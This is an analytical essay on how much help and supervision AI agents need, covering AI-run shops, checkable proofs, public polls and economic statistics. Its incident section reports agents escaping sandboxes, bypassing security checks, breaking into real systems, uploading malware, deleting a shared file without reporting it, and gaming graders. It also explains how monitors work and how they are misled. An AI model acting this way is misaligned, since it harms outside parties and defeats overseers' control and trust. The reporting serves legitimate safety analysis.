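The dismissal of an employee in August involved both assistance and supervision. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it, so it needed assistance from somebody who reminded it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna warned the employee repeatedly and then recommended dismissal. People supervised the decision by reviewing the recommendation before they carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).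 Most firms would keep this review however good the agent was, because a wrongful dismissal harms somebody and can end in court.

Luna's passivity supports Ruthenis better than its losses do, because Ruthenis expects a real AGI to take the initiative. Its instructions are to work proactively around the clock, yet Luna did not enforce its own policy until somebody brought the policy up. Pandey says such agents generally have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. After four months, Luna had also failed to get a permit for the awning and the shop sign. Carson thought a human manager would have had it long ago, though permits can take people a while too.

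A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm the same month had similar trouble. In its first week of stocktaking, the agent in charge, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that they would probably explode. To avoid spoiled tomatoes, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for sandwiches meant to be fresh. Willison (2026) relays these stories from Andon Labs in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Andon Labs also says that both businesses improve noticeably with each new model.

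### Proofs and circuits that a program can check

Some work has a much clearer test of success than running a shop. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, one of them open since 1999. According to Huxiu, the company published a 249-page manuscript and proofs that a computer can check step by step.

An agent writes every definition and step of such a proof in a formal language. A small program, the proof checker, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects any other step at once and identifies the line. Nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing, so sounding confident doesn't help the agent.

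The checker also makes the work easier to divide. In Lean, the most widely used of these languages in mathematics, an agent can state an intermediate result, mark its proof as missing and carry on as if it were true. Another agent can supply the proof later. As long as the statement stays the same, the two pieces will fit together, and the software lists any proofs still missing. In an ordinary project, a manager would spend much of the week making sure that people's work fitted together.

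An automatic score can also help on tasks that don't involve a proof. In *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude*, Anthropic described eight circuits to Claude in ordinary language and supplied a program that scored each design. Claude did most of the work by itself, and its circuits beat the best published ones, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. It had no better designs to copy, so an automatic score can apparently save a lot of management even when nobody has planned the steps.

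| Case | Goal | Who planned the work | How mistakes came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Make a profit | Claudius | Customers and staff noticed them | Restocked and corrected false beliefs |
| Office shop, second phase | Make a profit | Claudius, with procedures written by people | As before, plus required price checks | Approved purchases and stopped bad deals |
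| Andon Market | Make a profit | Luna | Employees and customers noticed them | Approved large purchases, overrode instructions, reviewed a dismissal |
| Quantum circuits | Beat published designs | Mostly Claude | A program scored each design | Wrote the descriptions and supplied the scoring program |

### What the check has to be like

The obvious explanation for the contrast is that agents need much less management when they have an automatic check that is easy to run. They can use it to find errors, redo the work and determine when it is finished. People then have to supply only the goal and a check that they trust.

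A shop also has an automatic score, its bank balance, but this gives slower and vaguer feedback than a proof checker, which identifies the faulty line before anyone builds on it. Claudius and Luna both had a balance, and Luna's was shown on a screen to the dollar. If Claudius gives a foolish discount on Monday, the monthly profit is slightly lower, but the figure doesn't show that the discount was the cause. Low sales in San Francisco could be due to high prices, dull stock or a sunny week when people went to the beach.

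Mistakes in a shop also cost money immediately. An agent can try an intermediate result forty times and keep the version that passes, but it can't find a legal onion contract by signing many and discarding the rest. That is a good reason to have a person review purchases first, as Anthropic did, but nobody needs to approve each attempted proof.

*Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Starbucks abandoned an automated system for counting stock after nine months. The system miscounted and slowed the baristas down. The number of milk cartons on a shelf is definite, but to check the system's count somebody has to count the cartons again, and then the system has saved no work. The system may simply have been bad at recognising cartons. Even so, the case suggests that having a correct answer doesn't help if checking against it takes as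 much work as the job itself.

The check must also be hard to pass with bad work. Most of the tests in SWE-Serve, for example, passed a lot of software that did not work. Seymour Cash was also an automatic check, and it approved eight of every nine requests. A proof checker is much more reliable because it applies fixed rules that persuasion can't change.

Even so, a proof checker can't show whether an agent has proved the right thing, or anything new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems pointed out that the model had only found existing published solutions, and OpenAI deleted the post, as Huxiu recounts. A proof checker would have accepted a correct copy of those solutions, because it has no record of published work. Somebody also has to read the final statement and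 the definitions it uses, and check that no unproved assumption has slipped in. The amount of reading depends on the length of the statement rather than the proof, so supervising even a long proof can take little reading.

### Where the explanation falls short

The second phase of Project Vend partly supports this account. Claudius sold below cost less often once it could see what it had paid, which made checking a price a simple comparison of two numbers. But the procedures also helped, even though they did not verify anything. Claudius did better when it had to look things up before answering, although no program could determine whether a price was right for the market. This suggests that people can write down some of their help once, even for work that no machine can grade.

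Agents also seem to need less help with open-ended work as models improve. Andon Labs reports that its real businesses improve with each model release, but it doesn't count interventions to measure the improvement. If agents later ran shops at a profit with little help, the checkability explanation would describe only an earlier stage in their development, when they needed something else to tell them they were wrong before they could correct themselves.

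Running a shop also involves other people. Claudius had to deal with customers who wanted to cheat it, and Luna with an employee who came late. Neither problem arises when proving a theorem. Andon Labs' simulation, Vending-Bench, keeps the business but removes the real people. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, over tens of thousands of steps. An early test went badly wrong when Claude Sonnet 3.5 concluded that its bank account had been hacked and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline, only weeks after Claudius had been giving away tungsten cubes in the real office. Claudius ran on an older, weaker model, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that the customers caused a good part of the difficulty.

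The quantum circuit work is slight evidence against Ruthenis's view, because Claude had a score but no plan to follow. He could answer that Claude used the score to decide which attempts to keep, a choice users normally make for a model. The cases do support him on who decides what is worth doing, since people chose the circuits and posed the mathematical problems. When an agent did choose, it filled a shop with things that SFGate's reporter compared to joke Christmas presents.

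### Who reports the cases

Nearly everything known about these projects comes from companies that sell AI models. Anthropic's circuits and OpenAI's proofs were successes, and a failed project would have made a much less attractive announcement. Outsiders can run a checker on the published proofs, but no program can verify how much people helped the model find them. One success also doesn't show how often a similar project would work.

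Anthropic deserves more trust about Claudius because it published its own model's failures at length. Andon Labs has more complicated interests. Its main customers are AI laboratories that want to know how well their models act alone, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. In Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, it advertises organisations "without humans in the loop" and predicts that by 2027 models will be useful without any software built around them except safety controls. It therefore has a reason to describe its agents as independent. It also benefits from funny failures, such as the exploding eggs, because they bring more publicity than a month of correct orders. It partly makes up for this by publishing the shop's accounts and instructions.

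The visiting journalists had no such interest, but they saw little. SFGate's reporter found the shop empty on one sunny afternoon. When Carson spoke to IEEE Spectrum, he was an hour into his shift and had seen two customers, neither of whom bought anything. These visits fit the poor sales figures, but a visitor can learn almost nothing in an hour about how often the shop's manager needs help.

Starting many businesses and reporting on all of them gives better evidence than stories about single businesses. Andon Labs has begun to do this with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and try to make a real profit. Eight of the businesses on its page, including one that prints same-day funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. In September 2026 the company also opened a waiting list for Pion, the software behind its shops, so that other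 people can hand a business to an agent. It hopes to learn from far more kinds of business than it could run itself, but admits that many unattended businesses could mean more accidents.

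## Incident reports: agents that pursue a goal past the limits set for them

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, went four months without getting a permit for the shop's awning. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported the opposite fault in agents that reached a limit people had set and kept going. Thane Ruthenis expects a real AGI to exert optimisation pressure "from its own end". If that is the mark of AGI, current agents may already show some of it, though it is less clear that the pressure saves anybody work.

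### An hour spent looking for a way out

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) compares the long-running model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances with earlier models. The company had let some of its staff use the new model. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction in their sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent works. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

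In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a way of adjusting the learning rate that improved the result considerably. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then followed the contest's instructions and published. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

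The model needed no help with the research or with publishing it, whereas earlier models had given up on publishing. Part of the trouble was simply that OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember helped them stay within their limits, so better models might need less supervision in this respect. In another case, which forgetfulness doesn't explain, the model got past an automatic security check and told the user it was doing so.

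OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole run. Permission prompts for single actions were no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and ask the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

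### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's most serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the tests had left them connected by mistake. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

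Anthropic blamed this partly on "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when that could do harm. It also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, repeatedly concluding that the internet it had reached was a simulation despite plenty of evidence that it was real. When researchers restarted the run from various points and made that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same results without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

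The conditions were unusual because Anthropic had switched off the normal safeguards and the task was to attack something. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

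Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases, some of them on US government websites. For instance, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and reached data that required a fee or special access. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. These cases are more relevant to everyday management than the attacks because some involve Anthropic staff using Claude.

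Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. The company had already added a safeguard that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the safeguard blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

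### OpenAI's second pause

In OpenAI's worst incident, in July 2026, thousands of agents got out of their test environment, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its controls. On 20 September, another agent, which was supposed to have no internet access, sent questions to a public chatbot during an information-search task. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes that the tighter controls were insufficient. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap in its network controls was closed and had tested the system further.

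OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the arrangements that followed. Training of the most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and the strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI adds in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It hopes eventually to match the evidence-based safety arguments that other dangerous industries use.

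Supervision also delayed a product. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and the company needed to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model's persistence, which would have saved users some work, therefore contributed to the delay.

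### Cheating does not simply rise with ability

In tests published in December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan found that the strongest models did not cheat the most. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the score, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

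GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ nearly eightfold even between models from the same company.

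The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best-known incidents. Their training may have improved since the summer, or their models may behave better when they recognise a test. The rates also don't measure severity, and one attack on another company matters more than many small shortcuts. Results were worse on harder tasks. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. Still, the spread in Gray Swan's figures makes it hard to treat rule-breaking as a sign of approaching AGI.

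### Pleasing the grader

An agent can also work hard towards a goal its user did not ask for. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the grader can be fooled, the model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Anthropic saw signs of this in February 2026, when a model in training began to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

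It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whom a model is trying to please, because graders and users usually want the same thing. If a model starts using a certain style of code after learning that its grader prefers it, it may want the reward, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. To separate these explanations, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained a model on invented documents in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) until it believed that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They could then see whose wishes it followed.

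The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. The later versions favored the grader more. Released models do get safety training, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can teach, not what every product does. Still, it means that an agent's persistence doesn't prove it shares its user's goal. If an AI travel agent had been graded only on its final summary, it might work on making that summary convincing while the hotel dates were still wrong. The woman in Leeds would see the agent working hard and have more reason to check the booking.

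### Less assistance and more supervision

A persistent agent needs less help than one that stops at every obstacle, but somebody has to check how it got past each obstacle. The weaker agent's habit of giving up was also a safeguard that took no work to maintain. A spending limit with a loophole still works for an agent that never looks for loopholes, but the owner of a more persistent agent has to close the loophole or watch for the agent using it.

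Companies can use software for much of the monitoring, but OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored runs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). People still have to respond to the alarms. Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitor must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

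This human work may fall much more slowly than the misbehaviour does. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If an agent cheats in 62.8% of 1,000 runs, the monitor raises about 584 alarms, nearly all of them justified. If the agent cheats in 0.8%, it raises about 57, only seven of them justified. Cheating has fallen by a factor of almost 80, but alarms have fallen only by a factor of ten, and the reviewer now spends most of her time on false ones. She may well start to dismiss alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

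Monitors can also be misled. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour.

Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Firms already put more controls on a finance director than on a trainee because the director can do more damage, even though she needs far less help.

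More supervision is not inevitable, however. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. If the rate fell close to zero and stayed there outside simulations, firms could reasonably relax some of their checks. But 30% is far too high to justify that, and a model that cheats less often may get access to more valuable systems.

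### Whether this is the pressure Ruthenis meant

The incidents suggest that current models can keep working without somebody continually pushing them. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models stayed on their tasks despite repeated setbacks. The optimisation pressure came from the systems themselves, and there was more of it than Ruthenis saw in the models of early 2025.

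He could fairly reply that it was very narrow. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to coordinate with other agents or evade oversight. OpenAI's agents acted in large numbers in July, but they were trying to get the answers to a test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents overstepped their limits, includes 25 that also involved deception. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, and they seem far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

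The pressure may also come from faulty training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and, in simulations, broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such incidents, but the experiment shows that a model can acquire this kind of persistence without a broad understanding of its situation.

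Ruthenis also expects an AGI to have "lucidity", and Mythos 5 had little of it when it explained away the evidence that its targets were real. OpenAI's model improved on a public record and found a hole in its sandbox. But it followed a contest's general instructions instead of a direct order from the people it worked for, when a competent employee would have known which to follow or asked.

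## Polls and economic statistics: how much has been noticed

By autumn 2026, the public was worried about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, opens with recent warnings about rogue agents and reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This seems to conflict with Sam Altman's prediction that OpenAI could launch the first AGI "and no one cares that much", but people can worry about AI without thinking that AGI has arrived. They might notice the products, recognise one of them as AGI, or notice effects on the economy and their own lives, and the evidence differs for each.

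### Who uses the products

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported that 1.2 billion people a week were using ChatGPT in September 2026, about one in seven people worldwide. Altman had reported more than 800 million in October 2025. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. The two figures can't be added together because many people use both, and a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week.

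Agents have a much smaller audience than chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA). That is a quick start, but it is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and people who open an account don't necessarily use the agent to run their errands.

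Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 96% had heard or read something about AI and 87% had heard of chatbots, but about half did not use chatbots. YouGov (2026) found in the same month that 63% of Americans had used some kind of AI but only 23% used it regularly.

People have therefore noticed the products, at least in the United States, where nearly all of these polls come from. But attention has not kept growing as the models have become more capable. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center they had heard "a lot" about AI rose by about seven points a year, from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and then only to 48% in 2026. (A small change in the question's wording may have affected the last figure.) About half of Americans were still outside that group, so the share had room to keep rising.

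*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found no growth in awareness or use of AI within 2026 either. The center interviewed largely the same people in early spring and in summer. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The fall in use may be seasonal, since fewer people are studying in July, or some people may no longer think of a search engine's written answer as AI. The summer interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show how much attention that incident drew.

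Using AI also teaches people little about what it can do. In the autumn of 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette gave 2,000 American adults a list of abilities and asked which ones AI already had. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, reports that just under half answered correctly about whether AI can deceive people, and fewer did so about whether it can act to avoid being shut down. People with high and moderate scores on these questions used AI about as often as adults overall. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day has no particular reason to find out that a related model can run for ten hours inside another company's computers.

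### Whether anyone noticed AGI

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". A good test of whether people noticed would have been to poll the same people before and after that date on whether they thought AGI existed. The available evidence is older and more indirect.

Long before any large AI company claimed that AGI had arrived, many people thought it had. The entertainment site BroBible reported that 30% of respondents said AGI already existed in a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, which ran it in three waves between 2021 and 2023. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, blamed companies that build their brands around terms like AGI and have an incentive to exaggerate.

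But the respondents may have used the term loosely. According to the Sentience Institute, the survey's median forecast was two years for AGI and five for "human-level" AI, even though most researchers treat the two as nearly the same thing. The survey gave no definitions, and people seem to have taken "general" to describe something weaker than "human-level". If so, the 30% were calling chatbots general in this weaker sense rather than noticing a milestone, and their view was close to that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks early language models were already general.

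Bryson Gillette avoided the word "AGI" in its poll and asked about "expert-level AI", which it described as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled professionals at research, medicine, law and running a company. 75% of respondents expected somebody to develop such AI, and 15% expected something to prevent it. 67% expected "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at nearly all mental work, and 23% did not.

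Three weeks later YouGov asked Americans a different question for Yahoo. According to Android Central (2025), 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If both samples represented the same public, at least 28% of people (61 + 67 − 100) would have expected superhuman AI in one poll and said in the other that it would probably never come. Some of them may have been unsure, since people can answer "somewhat likely" without a firm view. But opinions that depend so heavily on the wording of the question are poor evidence that people would recognise AGI.

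The launch of Astra was also easy to miss as a historic event. Only a limited group of organisations could use the model on the day it was announced, and paying ChatGPT customers had to wait some days. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced new models the same week. Fried noted that much of the discussion was about whether OpenAI had made its models harder for people to monitor.

Four weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. Between the two polls, OpenAI had declared the AGI era, its agents had attacked another company, and a model had disproved a famous conjecture. Quinnipiac asked about harm, not AGI, so the poll could have missed a change in what people thought the models were. Still, people who believed that a machine equal to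 a human professional had just gone on sale would probably have revised their expectations.

The wording of a November poll is a smaller clue. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. By then AI had already solved several that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The future tense is a safe, neutral choice when writing for people who don't follow mathematics, but it made something OpenAI had announced in May sound like a prediction.

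This is the most defensible version of "barely noticed." A company's president can say in front of reporters that AGI is here without the public treating it as a turning point. This supports Altman's forecast less than it seems to, because the public may have been right not to. If Astra is not AGI, its launch shows only that people ignore a disputed claim. It is little evidence of how they would react to a system that nobody could reasonably deny was AGI, which is the case Thane Ruthenis had in mind.

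### People do care

Altman's remark looks less accurate if he meant that people would be indifferent. In the March edition of the same poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*). In October, 64% of Americans told another pollster, AP-NORC, that it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That worry crosses party lines (Associated Press, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

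In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference for slowing over stopping, and most of its respondents worried that models would act on their own to harm people. However, Americans seem to fear people misusing AI more than AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

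Americans already had clear opinions about AI in 2025, when Gallup found them evenly split. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that 49% saw AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use, and 49% saw it as very different and a threat. The first group roughly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology. Gallup (2026) has since found that Americans became less positive about AI, young adults most of all.

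None of these figures shows how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. People who are asked about AI for ten minutes will express plenty of concern about it, but the same people might never have mentioned it if asked what the government should deal with first. Votes are better evidence of how much an issue matters to people than the worries they express when a pollster asks.

### Votes about data centres

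American voters decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Data centres have drawn enough political attention for voters to act against them.

It was not a vote about AGI. Opponents campaigned on electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a warehouse that used as much power might have met the same reception. The two Annenberg surveys support this reading, because opposition to data centres jumped between spring and summer while opinions about AI itself stayed put:

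| Answer | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the change in the last row is too large to be due to chance. If people had turned against data centres because they had turned against AI, the second row should have risen too. In the summer, 60% of heavy AI users opposed data centres, compared with 64% of people who never used AI. People can like ChatGPT and still not want a large, noisy data centre near their home.

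The measures still affect how quickly AI's effects are felt. Voters who care only about their water can slow the construction of the computers that AGI would run on, and so limit AGI without having thought much about it.

### Growth, productivity and jobs

National statistics show the boom in data-centre construction more clearly than the use of AI. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The figure is small relative to the spending because GDP counts only what a country produces. If a firm spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on imported chips and equipment, GDP rises by $30 million. Furman's estimate rose to about 0.6% when he included the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

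This is an effect of investment in AI, and it would exist even if nobody used the computers. Whether AI makes people more productive is a separate question, and Furman called the signs of it "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, according to Axios. That is fast, but the rate projects a single quarter's growth over a full year, and a good deal of that growth came from consumer spending and the building boom itself.

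So far, the aggregate figures support Altman's view. American productivity statistics alone give no reason to suspect that a machine has just learned to do a week's programming. Employees' share of national income is a possible exception. The International Business Times reported that it fell to 49.6% in the third quarter and was heading for its first full year below half since records began in 1929. Profits from the AI boom could be part of the reason, but many other things affect that share.

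Some groups of workers have seen larger changes. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in October 2026 that call centres around the world employed 5.3% fewer people than in December 2023, when their employment peaked after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, which suggests but doesn't prove a connection. The decline is only about 2% a year, which is slow for a job that consists of talking and typing, the things language models do best.

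The figures for young workers are worse. According to Huxiu, people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI hold 19% fewer jobs than expected. That figure depends on the estimate of expected jobs, and high interest rates or a slump in hiring by software firms could explain some of it. Huxiu also cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely to be hiring. AI may create work, or firms that are already growing may have the money to try it. The two findings could both be true if firms are hiring experienced people to direct the AI but no longer hiring beginners to do the work it now does.

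### What an average leaves out

A large change for one group can easily be lost in national figures. Suppose a country has 150 million jobs, and young people in exposed occupations would normally hold 3 million of them. A 19% shortfall is 570,000 jobs. If two thirds of those young people find other work, total employment is lower by 190,000, or about 0.13%. Ordinary fluctuations would hide a drop of that size, even though it would greatly affect the lives of the graduates concerned.

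Call centres show the same thing across countries. While the worldwide total was falling, contact centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times. A global average hides both the town that lost its largest employer and the Manila suburb that gained one. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. They still count as employed, so their loss would show up only in wage data, if at all.

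GDP also leaves out benefits that nobody pays for. If the woman in Leeds has a free AI agent plan her trip to Lisbon and saves a travel agent's £40 fee, the £40 drops out of GDP until she spends it on something else. GDP also doesn't count the evening she saves by not comparing hotels herself.

People's own accounts suggest that the averages miss something. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), a February poll of 1,741 American voters, found that 58% thought AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years earlier, including 23% who said very different. Another 34% said AI had not changed their lives much. "Noticeably different" could mean losing a job or seeing strange pictures on Facebook, so the poll provides little evidence about the size of the effects. But it contradicts the idea that people have noticed none.

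People expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In the Annenberg surveys, 58% thought AI would be bad for jobs over the next ten years, while 29% worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. Among people who work, the share worried was still only about 41%. It was higher, at nearly half, among workers aged 30 to 49, many of whom have decades of work ahead of them.

The claim of slow effects therefore still holds for national growth and productivity up to late 2026, but it is already wrong for some occupations and age groups. We can't infer from either fact how long the national figures will remain steady. During electrification, American productivity stayed flat for about three decades before surging in the 1920s.

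### Faster research inside Anthropic

The public can't see some effects because companies keep them private. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

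At double speed, Anthropic makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. If it uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, its lead over the public equals a year of progress at the old pace, twice what the same delay used to give it.

Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That worry is reasonable, since describing what makes research faster also shows others how to do it. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so even a careful reader of the company's official publications would have underestimated it.

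Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The policy applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had made the decision "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what current models had done. METR, by contrast, estimates that AI caused most of an acceleration that has already happened. The two could be consistent if the policy's threshold is higher than METR's factor of two, but confirming this would require the missing evidence.

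This is the clearest case of a large effect that people outside a company can hardly see, and it is a problem for both sides of the original exchange. Ruthenis expected everyone to know, and Altman expected inertia to slow the effects. An AI company's research department has very little inertia, so a capable system would have its first effects there, but it also has the strongest reasons for secrecy.

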